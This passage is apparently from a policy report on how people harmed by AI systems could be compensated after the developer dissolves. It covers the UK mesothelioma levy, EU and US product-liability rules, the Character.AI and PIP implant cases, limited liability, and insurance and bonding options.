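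By March 2025 the scheme had awarded £335.1 million to 2,290 people, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme annual statistics April 2014 to March 2025* (2025). About £57 million of this went back to the government to repay benefits. The scheme had approved 68 per cent of the applications it had decided. The levy on insurers was £28.6 million in 2024–25, and the minister responsible, Stephen Timms, set the next one at £24 million in *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme Levy 2025-26*.

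Payments depend only on the patient's age at diagnosis. They began at 80 per cent of what a court would typically award, and rose to 100 per cent for people diagnosed from 10 February 2015. They then fell behind inflation and rising court awards. In November 2025 the government raised them by 49 per cent, and a 75-year-old now gets £211,996 instead of £142,279, according to the law firm RWK Goodman (2025). The increase does not apply to anyone diagnosed before 4 November. *Asbestos claims lawyers welcome increase to Mesothelioma Scheme awards* (2025), from Leigh Day, a firm that represents victims, criticises this cut-off and the lack of any payment for private treatment, which can cost tens of thousands of pounds.

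Of the four arrangements, this one deals best with a developer that has dissolved without money or insurance. A similar AI fund could pay the triage patient even if there was no one to sue, and it could collect from new companies as old ones disappeared. A voluntary fund would probably fail for the reason the British government gave, since a developer that refused to contribute could undercut those that did.

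It is less obvious who should pay for AI harms. British insurers had collected premiums for this kind of risk and then lost the records. AI developers have no such shared obligation, and a careful one could reasonably object to paying for a careless rival that went bankrupt. A levy based only on market share would charge both at the same rate, and if the careless one failed, its competitors would compensate its victims. The case for a levy is stronger if developers all benefit from rules that let them fail without paying, or if the levy rises with the risk each one creates.

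### Paying for harm that has other possible causes

The British scheme can use a simple form because mesothelioma is a signature disease, meaning that it almost always has the same cause, which in Britain is asbestos. The scheme does not cover lung cancer, which asbestos can also cause but which is common among smokers. Most AI harms look more like lung cancer, because they could also have had another cause, such as a nurse's mistake or earlier loneliness.

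In the earlier example, 30 of every 100 patients in the triage patient's group needed an urgent referral, and the model missed 10 of them. Suppose it missed only 6 out of 30 in other groups. The flaw would then account for 4 of the 10 missed cases, and the other 6 would have been missed anyway. If nobody can tell which 4 the flaw caused, each of the 10 patients has a 40 per cent chance of having been missed because of it. All 10 could lose in court, where they must show that the flaw was more likely than not the cause.

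A fund could instead pay each of the 10 patients 40 per cent of their loss. If they had each lost $200,000, it would pay $80,000 per person, or $800,000 in total, the same as paying the 4 real victims in full. The developer or the levy-payers would pay the right amount, but the 4 victims would get less than half of what they had lost, and the other 6 patients would be paid for errors the flaw had not caused.

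Loose eligibility criteria would make this worse. At ten of the trusts RAND studied, conditions other than cancer made up 86 per cent of the claims paid in 2007 and 2008 and accounted for 37 per cent of the money. Many of these claims were no doubt genuine, but every payment leaves less for the most seriously ill. An AI fund that accepted anyone who had used a chatbot and felt worse afterwards could use up its money in the same way.

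AI claims could be easier to prove than asbestos claims in one respect. If the year-2 model and the patient's data still exist, an expert can run her case through that model and through a version without the flaw. If only the version without the flaw recommends an urgent referral, she was probably one of the 4. Doctors have no such test to show whether a lung-cancer patient would have avoided the disease without asbestos. An AI fund that used the test could pay most of the real victims in full for the same $800,000.

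## Who else can be held liable in the developer's place?

Before relying on a fund, the triage patient's lawyers would look for another organisation that helped bring the model to her and can still pay. Usually she must show that this organisation was itself at fault, or that the law holds it liable without fault because of its role in supplying the product. Only a few laws make someone else pay because the developer cannot.

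| Possible defendant | Usual legal basis | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer (here, the hospital) | Negligence | It was careless in choosing, setting up or checking the model, and this made her illness worse |
| A firm that built the model into its own product | Strict product liability | The product was defective and the defect injured her |
| An importer or seller | Strict product liability | The same, and often that the maker is abroad, insolvent or impossible to sue |
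| A technology partner | Liability for a component, or for aiding a wrong | It supplied a defective part or helped to build it in, or it knew of the wrong and gave substantial help |
| A certifier | Negligence | It owed patients a duty of care and did its checks badly |
| The parent company | Its own negligence, or abuse of the company form | It took charge of safety, or the subsidiary was not really a separate company |
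| The founders | Their own wrongdoing | They personally took part in it |

### The hospital

The hospital is the easiest defendant to find. It knows which model it bought, it chose the cut-off for urgency, and as the nurse's employer it is liable for the nurse's mistakes.

A claim against a deployer can succeed without any evidence from the developer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt had a screenshot of the wrong answer, which contradicted another page of the airline's website.

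The triage patient's case is less clear. She must show that a careful hospital would have compared the model's accuracy across groups of patients, and the hospital could reply that hardly anyone did. Even the four research teams in the review by Alamoudi and colleagues had not made that comparison. Courts can find a whole profession's usual practice careless, but they are reluctant to do so in medicine.

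The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped with claims of this kind by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a careless developer or user of an AI system had caused the harmful output. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the EU's AI Act was enough. For now, a European patient who sues a hospital must prove negligence under national law.

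### Europe's chain of liable businesses

Claims against suppliers are about to become easier in Europe under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.) Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless someone modifies them so much that they count as new.

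The directive treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable without fault for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not covered by themselves, so the triage patient could claim but someone wrongly refused a loan by a model could not. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money.

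Suppose the triage patient lives in the EU and year 0 is 2027. If another company had built the model into its hospital-records software, that company would be liable for the model's defects alongside the developer. She could collect the full amount from whichever company still existed, whereas under California's rule for the drug DES she would lose the missing company's share. The records company would normally try to recover some of the money from the developer, but after a dissolution it would probably get nothing. If the developer is small, a contract may rule out such recovery even while the developer is in business. The records company therefore has a good reason to check that its supplier is financially sound.

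A company that substantially modifies a model outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. This could cover a buyer that fine-tunes the triage model, if the change creates or increases a risk in a way the developer's risk assessment had not foreseen. The buyer can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not change. That may be hard to prove for fine-tuned weights, because training can alter the whole model. The rule would not help the patient, because the unmodified model scored her in year 2.

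If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer and the developer's authorised representative, a person or company in the EU formally appointed to act for it. If neither exists, she can sue a company that handled tasks such as storing and dispatching the product, though software seldom needs one. An American developer that sold online access directly to the hospital might have had no importer, but it should have had an authorised representative, because EU law requires medical device makers based outside the EU to appoint one.

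Oddly, the patient may have an importer or a representative to sue if the dissolved developer was American, but not if it was German. The dealer that sold the model to the hospital is liable only if it fails to name a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. That rule is meant for makers nobody can identify, not for makers that have closed, so the dealer could probably satisfy it by naming the dissolved company. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Denmark plans to keep a separate rule under which a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous. That would help the patient only if the dealer had contributed to the danger.

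The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. Supplying software in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial. Many AI developers publish a model's weights without the training code and data, and it is uncertain whether such a model qualifies as open source.

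The directive lets EU countries use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money, when the liable companies are insolvent or have ceased to exist. A country could therefore create a levy on AI developers like the British one for mesothelioma, but no country has to.

### What a European claimant must prove

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile new documents from information it holds. If the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product lacked logging that the law required.

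The directive's disclosure rules work best against the developer itself. An importer can disclose only the evidence it has, and it may never have had the developer's evaluation records. In that case, the patient could not rely on a refusal to disclose them. If the company that bought the developer's assets has the records but is not a defendant, the directive does not help the patient get them, because it leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

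She may therefore need a different presumption, for claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity. Machine learning is one of the examples of such complexity in the directive's preamble, and she could use the presumption without explaining how the model works. She would have to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. In the earlier example, 10 in every 100 patients wrongly got no urgent referral, and the flaw accounted for 4 of those 10. It is unclear whether a 40 per cent chance counts as "likely".

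Alternatively, she could prove the defect by showing that the model missed urgent cases more often in her group than in others. The court would then presume causation if such a defect typically causes her kind of injury, as it does delayed treatment. The defendant could rebut the presumption by arguing that 6 of the 10 patients would have been missed anyway. If a copy of the year-2 model still exists, re-running it could settle the argument.

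A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. What the company itself knew does not matter. A triage developer that never compared groups of patients could not use this defence, since that method was well known by 2027. A developer therefore gains nothing under this part of the directive by failing to look for defects, whereas it can gain under Delaware's rule on reserves for unknown claims.

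### Ten years, or twenty-five

A claimant must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company liable for it. She must also sue before a final deadline, normally ten years after the product went on the market. The triage patient learns of the flaw in year 8, so she must sue by year 10. Minor updates do not restart the ten years, but a substantial modification restarts them for the modified product.

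The final deadline becomes 25 years if the claimant could not sue within ten because of "the latency of a personal injury". According to the preamble, this means an injury whose symptoms are slow to emerge according to medical evidence. That fits asbestos disease and might fit a psychiatric illness that develops over years of conversations with a chatbot. But it fits the triage patient badly, because her symptoms were obvious in year 2 and only their cause was hidden. If the auditor had found the flaw in year 11, she would probably have been too late to sue. Many AI injuries may have hidden causes like hers.

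### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer and that twelve others had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), bringing the total to at least four. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress by the summer. The deadline also applies to Northern Ireland, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026).

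If a country misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, a claimant there cannot normally enforce the directive against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to sue the state for losses the delay caused.

The national laws will also differ a little. Finland will not let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, whereas Germany keeps that defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain. Companies may challenge that wording, because the directive generally forbids countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules.

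### American sellers when the maker cannot pay

Under traditional American strict liability, a person injured by a defective product can sue any business that sold it, including the retailer. Many states now protect sellers that did not make the product and did nothing wrong. But several withdraw that protection when the manufacturer cannot pay or cannot be sued, so that the loss falls on the seller rather than the victim.

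| State | When an innocent seller can be liable |
|---|---|
| Texas | The maker is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction |
| Washington | No solvent maker can be served with a lawsuit, or the claimant very probably could not collect from one |
| Illinois | The maker no longer exists, cannot be sued or cannot pay, or the deadline for suing it has passed |

These differences matter when a company pays its known debts before dissolving. The triage developer did so in year 4, so a seller in Texas could argue that the developer was never insolvent. The patient could reply that a company nobody can sue any more is outside the court's jurisdiction. The Illinois statute avoids this dispute by expressly covering a maker that no longer exists. In Illinois, the claimant first sues the seller, which can leave the case by identifying the maker. She can bring the seller back if the maker no longer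 exists.

The patient can hold a seller liable in the developer's place only if someone resold the model, such as a software company that included it in a package for hospitals. Courts generally treat a hospital as providing a service, not as selling the equipment it uses. She would also have to persuade the court that the software is a product.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle this last point by treating AI systems as products under federal law. It would let people sue developers over careless design, inadequate warnings and dangerous defects. A deployer that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it would be liable as if it were the developer. The triage hospital did neither. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, but that would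 not help against a developer that has dissolved. Lawmakers who want a deployer to be liable in place of a missing developer could adapt the wording of the Illinois statute.

### Google and the Character.AI claims

A large company may have supplied the developer with technology or money without owning it. Megan Garcia tested whether such a company can be liable when she sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google over her son's suicide. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google and left in 2021 after Google declined to release their work. In August 2024, Google rehired them and paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology. Garcia's son had died six months earlier, so her case against Google depended on what Google had done before the deal.

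In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the claims continue. She treated the Character.AI app as a product so far as Garcia was complaining about its design and not about the ideas the chatbots expressed. Conway accepted two possible grounds for Google's liability:

- Google could be liable as the maker of a component. A component maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially helped to build it into a product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had helped to integrate its language models into the app.
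- Google could be liable for aiding Character.AI's wrongdoing, if it knew of the wrong and gave substantial help. Garcia pointed to Google's own earlier concerns about the technology, and to the support it had given the company.

At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true. Google denied them, saying it was entirely separate from Character.AI and had not designed or managed any part of the app. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, and the case settled that October. No jury or appeal court decided whether Google was liable.

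The ruling still helps later claimants because it let a case against a technology partner survive long enough to settle, and such a partner may be able to pay when the developer cannot. But it would not make every supplier of a general-purpose model liable for what its customers build. If the triage developer had bought a sound language model and trained it on the wrong target, the supplier would have a strong defence. The patient would need evidence that the supplier's engineers had worked on the triage tool itself, and that evidence may have disappeared with the developer.

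### The certifier: PIP and TÜV Rheinland

For years, the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared to its certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. About 400,000 women worldwide had received its implants. With PIP gone, thousands of them sued TÜV Rheinland, whose approval of the quality system had allowed PIP to sell the implants in the EU.

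One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed and claimed €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance warning. Schmitt argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine business records, but that it did have to act on evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could then claim damages. Schmitt lost in the German courts.

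French courts took longer and came to a different result. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and France's highest civil court reopened the case in 2018. In another judgment, in 2017, a Toulon court ordered the certifier to pay some 20,000 women €3,000 each, about €60 million in total, as an advance on their damages. In May 2021, eleven years after PIP closed, the Paris Court of Appeal confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

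The triage patient could try the same approach against a body that had certified the model, but her claim would depend heavily on what that body had agreed to check. If it had agreed only to review the developer's paperwork, the Court of Justice's ruling suggests that it had no duty to test the model. Her claim would be stronger if the paperwork contained a warning sign, such as test results for only one group of patients. EU medical device law has since become stricter and now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years, so a certifier that failed to do this would be much easier to sue.

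Liability gives certifiers a reason to check more carefully, but a certifier that might have to compensate every patient of a failed customer would charge much higher fees or leave the market. PIP, the breast implant maker, had also deceived its certifier. If an AI developer hid nothing but never compared results across groups of patients, the certifier would have no false invoices to find, and would instead be at fault for not asking for the comparison.

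### The parent company and the founders

A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts, which is why James Hardie's asbestos victims had no clear claim on the wider group. American courts ignore the legal separation between parent and subsidiary, or "pierce the corporate veil", only in unusual cases. Typically, the parent must have dominated the subsidiary so completely that the two were not really separate, and treating them as separate must lead to fraud or injustice. Owning all the subsidiary's shares and appointing its directors is not enough.

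A claimant may have a better chance by showing that the parent company was itself negligent. David Chandler worked for a British subsidiary of the Cape group for about 18 months around 1960, loading bricks near an asbestos factory. He learned in 2007 that he had asbestosis. The subsidiary had dissolved, and it had no insurance covering the disease. In *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012), the Court of Appeal in England held that the parent had owed him a duty of its own because it was in the same line of business as the subsidiary, knew more about the dangers of asbestos, knew that asbestos dust was escaping, and should have foreseen that the subsidiary would rely on its expertise.

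AI groups often centralise safety testing, so a parent's specialists may well know more about a model than the subsidiary that sells it. If they tested and approved the triage model, the patient would have a claim similar to Chandler's. However, a parent can reduce its risk of liability by keeping its specialists away from the subsidiary's products, which could make those products more dangerous.

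Founders and directors are liable for wrongs in which they personally took part, even if they were acting for the company, but not just because they held the position. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Judge Conway let the plaintiff gather evidence on whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over the company's founders. Kentucky has also named them in its lawsuit. In a 2024 trade-mark case, the UK Supreme Court ruled that a director who causes a company to commit a wrong is jointly liable only if the director knew the facts that made the act wrongful, even when the company itself is liable without fault.

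The triage founders did not know about the flaw. The patient's claim against them would be much stronger if an engineer had proposed comparing groups of patients and a founder had refused. An email could prove this, but the company's email account probably closed in year 4.

### Should deployers pay for a developer that has gone?

If a hospital were liable whenever its supplier no longer existed, it would have a reason to choose suppliers carefully. Suppose two triage models are equally accurate. One costs $100,000, but its maker has a 2 per cent chance of closing and leaving $2 million in unpaid claims. The other costs $120,000, and its maker has insurance that will still pay after it closes. A hospital that owes nothing for its supplier's failures saves $20,000 by buying the first model, but one that must cover the unpaid claims expects to save $20,000 by buying the second, because those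 claims add an expected $40,000 to the cost of the first. Patients cannot make this choice because they usually do not know which model the hospital uses.

Hospitals can find a flaw like this one by comparing the model's scores with patients' later records, even though they cannot inspect its weights and may have no access to the developer's tests. Obermeyer and colleagues used the same combination of data to expose the bias in a commercial algorithm. The developer may never see what happened to the patients, so a large hospital can be better placed than the developer to notice the problem.

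A small clinic cannot do this alone. In the earlier example, the model missed 10 of every 30 urgent patients in one group and 6 of every 30 in the others. A clinic that had seen only 30 urgent patients of each kind could easily attribute a difference of four to chance. A hospital network with 3,000 of each would expect about 1,000 missed patients against 600, a difference that chance could hardly explain. A rule that made both pay in full would charge the clinic for a flaw it could not have detected. The clinic would probably also have to accept the developer's standard contract, with no power to demand insurance or test results. It might stop using triage software, even if the software was safer than the nurse working alone.

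Automatic liability makes more sense for companies that resell a model or build it into their own products. They earn money from the product, negotiate with the developer and can spread the cost over many customers. For deployers, it would be fairer to require them to monitor results, with a stricter duty for those with more patients. Small clinics could meet this duty by pooling their data. The triage patient might then recover damages from a large hospital that had ignored its own records, but not from a small clinic with too few patients to see the pattern. To compensate the clinic's patients, someone would have had to set money aside while the developer was still in business.

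## Can the money be secured before the developer fails?

Money set aside while a developer is in business can pay people who discover their injuries after the developer closes. Requiring developers to set money aside can also make them more careful, because a company that could never pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent that harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell.

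### A precaution that does not pay

Suppose a precaution costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected harm falls from $5 million a year to $2.5 million, so society gains $2.5 million for the $2 million spent. But a developer with $50 million in assets cannot lose more than $50 million. The precaution saves it only 0.5 per cent of that, or $250,000 a year. If there is an even chance that the developer will be gone when someone finds the harm, the saving drops to $125,000.

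| Developer's assets | Yearly saving if the harm appears at once | Yearly saving if the developer has an even chance of being gone |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| $400 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| $500 million or more | $2.5 million | $1.25 million |

A developer with more than $400 million has a financial reason to take the precaution if harm appears at once. But if the developer may disappear before the harm does appear, the precaution saves it at most $1.25 million, which is too little to justify the expense however rich the developer is. Latent harm can therefore make a company careless even if it could easily pay damages today.

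*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews a complication raised by the economist Randolph Beard. A company at risk of bankruptcy pays for precautions partly with money that its victims would otherwise receive after an accident. Precautions therefore cost the company less than their full price, and it might even take too many. Shavell answered that this hardly matters when accidents are unlikely. In the example, it lowers the real cost of the $2 million precaution by about $10,000.

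The calculation also leaves out reputation and future profits, which most companies care about. Economists have therefore studied how companies respond when the law changes how much they stand to lose.

### What companies do when they can avoid paying

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied workplace hazards that cause disease many years later. They reasoned that the delay gives a large company time to move dangerous tasks into small separate firms, which will have little money when the claims arrive. They tested this with a regression analysis of small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in the number of small corporations entering risky industries.

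Their study is about late claims, but its evidence is indirect, because new small firms may enter a risky industry for reasons unrelated to large companies avoiding liability. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compared pollution laws across American states, found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. It also found that strict liability reduced accidental pollution releases overall.

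The Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* allowed a cleaner test. The court held that a parent company must pay as the operator of an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site only if the parent itself operated the facility. Some regional appeals courts had previously made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary or could have. Others already used a narrow rule, so the decision changed little in their regions. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in the two sets of regions, using data on 6,953 parent companies.

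Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, but did not produce more goods or employ more people. Akey and Appel found the effect mainly in financially weak subsidiaries, as the theory predicts, since a parent needs protection only when its subsidiary cannot pay.

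The structure of a corporate group may matter too. Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of companies was associated with 39 per cent more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and groups with dirtier plants may have had other reasons to add layers.

### Texas makes oil companies post a bond

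A bond is a guarantee, usually from an insurer, to pay a fixed sum if a company fails to meet an obligation. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to have one, so that there would be money to plug their old wells. From March 2002, the rule applied to each company when it next renewed its yearly licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when they became subject to the rule. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to measure the rule's effects.

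| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of companies leaving the industry | From 16.5 per cent in 2001 to 28.3 per cent in 2002 |
| Largest fifth leaving | From 7.0 to 7.1 per cent |
| Wells that departing companies left unplugged | From about 16 a month to about 3 |
| Violations of the state's rules | Down about 23 per cent |
| Smaller companies' output | Down about 5 per cent |

Guarantors charged more to companies with weak finances or a poor safety record. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the small companies with the worst environmental records left the industry, and violations by large companies barely changed. Most of the affected production moved to larger companies with better records.

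Boomhower's study is the most useful of these for policy because it measures what happened when a government required money in advance. But plugging a well is a known task with a fairly predictable cost, and an inspector can check whether a company has done it, whereas nobody can inspect a triage model and certify that it will produce no more claims.

Companies can also avoid such costs by selling the asset. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracks hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that idle wells that had changed owners were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than those that had not. Wells owned by small companies were the least likely to have been plugged. Some of these sales make economic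 sense, because a small operator can run an old well more cheaply. Others may let a rich company pass the clean-up to a buyer that will go bankrupt before paying for it.

If a subsidiary supplied an AI group's old models, the group could sell that subsidiary to a buyer with little money, much as James Hardie moved its asbestos subsidiaries into a foundation.

### Insurance that ends with the company

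Many developers have liability insurance, but whether it pays a late claim depends on the type of policy. An occurrence policy covers injuries that happen while it is in force, even if the claim arrives decades later. The old policies that paid asbestos claims against dissolved companies were of this type. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive while it is in force, usually including those over mistakes made since an agreed earlier date. When a company closes and stops paying premiums, its claims-made cover ends, even for injuries the company has already caused.

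Technology companies commonly buy claims-made cover for errors in their products. It usually costs less at first than occurrence cover, and insurers like it because they can stop accepting new claims soon after the policy ends. A company that is closing can buy tail cover, also called an extended reporting period, which lets it report later claims about mistakes it made before the policy ended. Tail cover commonly lasts one to six years.

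The triage developer injured the patient in year 2 and dissolved in year 4, and she makes her claim in year 8.

| Developer's insurance | Does it respond to her claim? |
|---|---|
| Occurrence policy in force in year 2 | Yes |
| Claims-made policy that ended in year 4 | No |
| The same policy with three years of tail cover | No, because the tail ended in year 7 |
| The same policy with six years of tail cover | Yes, until year 10 |

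Suppose the developer's insurance cost $60,000 a year and the insurer wanted twice that for a six-year tail. The developer could have spent $120,000 to leave the patient a source of payment still available when she needed it. But few people involved in the closure have a reason to buy the tail. The directors are safe if they follow the dissolution rules, and every dollar spent on the tail reduces what the shareholders receive. A buyer that fears inheriting old claims could require the tail as a condition of the sale in year 3, and the hospital could require it in the original contract.

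Tail cover usually extends the time to report claims without raising the policy limit, so late claimants share whatever is left of the last policy's limit. Many policies also treat all claims from the same error as a single claim. Trout gives the example of a policy that pays at most $5 million per claim, even if one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits. A flaw in a triage model would probably count as a single error too. If it cost 200 patients $200,000 each, they would have $40 million in losses and at most $5 million in insurance under such a policy, or an average of $25,000 per person.

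There may also be a gap between types of policy. Many policies for software errors exclude bodily injury, whereas general liability policies cover it, often on an occurrence basis. But Trout expects general liability insurance to pay mainly when an AI system is part of a physical product, so a company that sells only medical software needs a policy that expressly covers injuries to patients.

### Can a buyer use the seller's old policies?

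A company that buys another's assets and inherits liability for its products does not automatically inherit its insurance. In *General Accident v. Superior Court* (1997), Western MacArthur had bought nearly all the assets of Western Asbestos, which then dissolved. Courts held Western MacArthur liable for asbestos products that Western Asbestos had distributed, and it asked Western Asbestos's insurers to pay. A California appeal court refused to create "an insurance relationship between strangers", according to FindLaw's *Product Liability Report* (2008). The court sent the case back to determine whether the sale contract had transferred the policies, or whether the sale had really been a merger.

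Federal judges had been more generous to the buyer in *Northern Insurance v. Allied Mutual* (1992). They let the policies pass to a company that had acquired "all the assets" because the injuries came from the seller's conduct before the sale and the transfer didn't increase the insurers' risk. The California decisions put more weight on the contract, and the court in *Quemetco* also thought it important that the insurers had never agreed to a transfer.

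A careful buyer would therefore list the old policies in the purchase contract, have the seller transfer them and ask the insurers to consent. It would also keep copies, since missing paperwork helped defeat the claimant in *Reinz*. If the triage developer had only claims-made cover, the seller may have nothing useful to transfer, because the old policies would not cover a claim made in year 8.

### Insurers begin to write AI out, and in

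Until recently, most policies did not mention AI. Trout found that insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for the kinds of AI losses seen by late 2025, such as false statements by chatbots. Courts also tend to interpret unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. But insurers were adding more exclusions as losses grew, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

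Some insurers saw a new market instead. In January 2026, Tran described major insurers testing policies for financial losses caused by chatbot errors. These losses are relatively easy to insure because the victim is known, the amount is clear and the claim arrives quickly. Tran argues that private insurance works much less well for widespread harm that develops slowly. The triage patient's injury is easy to describe once found, but an insurer setting a price in year 2 would have had no claims to learn from.

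An exclusion for generative AI might not affect a triage model that only produces a score, but it would affect a chatbot. Its effect on old injuries again depends on the type of policy. If an insurer adds an AI exclusion in year 3, an occurrence policy from year 2 still covers an injury from that year. Under claims-made insurance, the wording in force when the claim arrives normally applies, so the new exclusion can remove cover for injuries the model has already caused. The developer can lose this cover even if it stays in business and pays every premium.

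### Bonds, compulsory insurance, funds and pools

Governments could require AI developers to arrange money for future claims in several ways.

| Arrangement | Who pays once the developer has gone | Effect on the developer's care | Main problem with late AI claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | A guarantor, up to a fixed sum | Strong, if riskier companies pay more | Nobody knows when it is safe to release the bond |
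| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, within the policy's limits | Depends on how well the insurer can judge the risk | The policy may end with the company or exclude AI |
| Trust fund | The fund, while its money lasts | Weak, if all companies pay the same rate | The fund may be too small |
| Industry pool or mutual insurer | The pool's members or its reserves | Strong, if members check one another | Developers may not agree to join |

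A bond works only if it is large enough. A few years ago, the average bond for oil and gas wells on American federal land was about $2,100 per well. Public Citizen calculated that this would have covered about 6.5 per cent of even a low estimate of the clean-up costs. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) puts the minimum bond covering all of a company's wells in one state at $500,000. For a company with 100 wells, this is $5,000 per well, while plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000.

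A regulator can release an oil company's bond when the company has plugged its wells. An AI model has no similar endpoint, so its bond would have to last for a fixed period after the final sale, perhaps the ten years that many product-liability laws use. Because the company might stop paying premiums in year 4, the guarantor would probably demand the full price or a large deposit at the start. That ties up money a young company needs, but it protects an injured patient from the effects of a missed premium.

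Compulsory insurance costs a developer less than a deposit, because an insurer can pool the risks of many companies. If the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones, insurance also restores the incentive to take precautions, which limited assets remove. In the example at the start of this section, the precaution would cut a fully insured developer's expected claims by $2.5 million a year. If the insurer lowered the premium accordingly, the developer would have good reason to spend the $2 million.

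A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance would amount to a ban if no insurer would sell the cover. In 1983, at least a dozen companies offered pollution insurance in the United States, and more than 40 had formed a pool to share the risk. By the end of 1984, only about eight insurers still offered it worldwide, after the London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had withdrawn. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* reports that most of the remaining insurers covered small sites such as petrol stations and dry cleaners.

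Trust funds avoid this problem, since a levy can raise money whether or not insurers want to offer cover. The British mesothelioma scheme shows that a fund can pay victims who have nobody left to sue. But Trout expects no safety benefit from funds with a flat levy, like the American oil-spill fund with its fixed charge per barrel, and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Mutuals have often done more to prevent losses than insurers owned by outside investors, because members pay for one another's accidents and know the industry well. In a mutual, AI developers could check one another's testing more expertly than an ordinary insurer could. But they are also competitors with secrets to protect, and they might all prefer a low standard.

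For latent harm, the terms of the arrangement matter more than its form. A law that only required developers to have insurance would not help the triage patient if developers could comply by buying a claims-made policy. The law would have to require occurrence cover, or tail cover that the developer pays for while still in business.

### Which AI developers could pay $20 billion?

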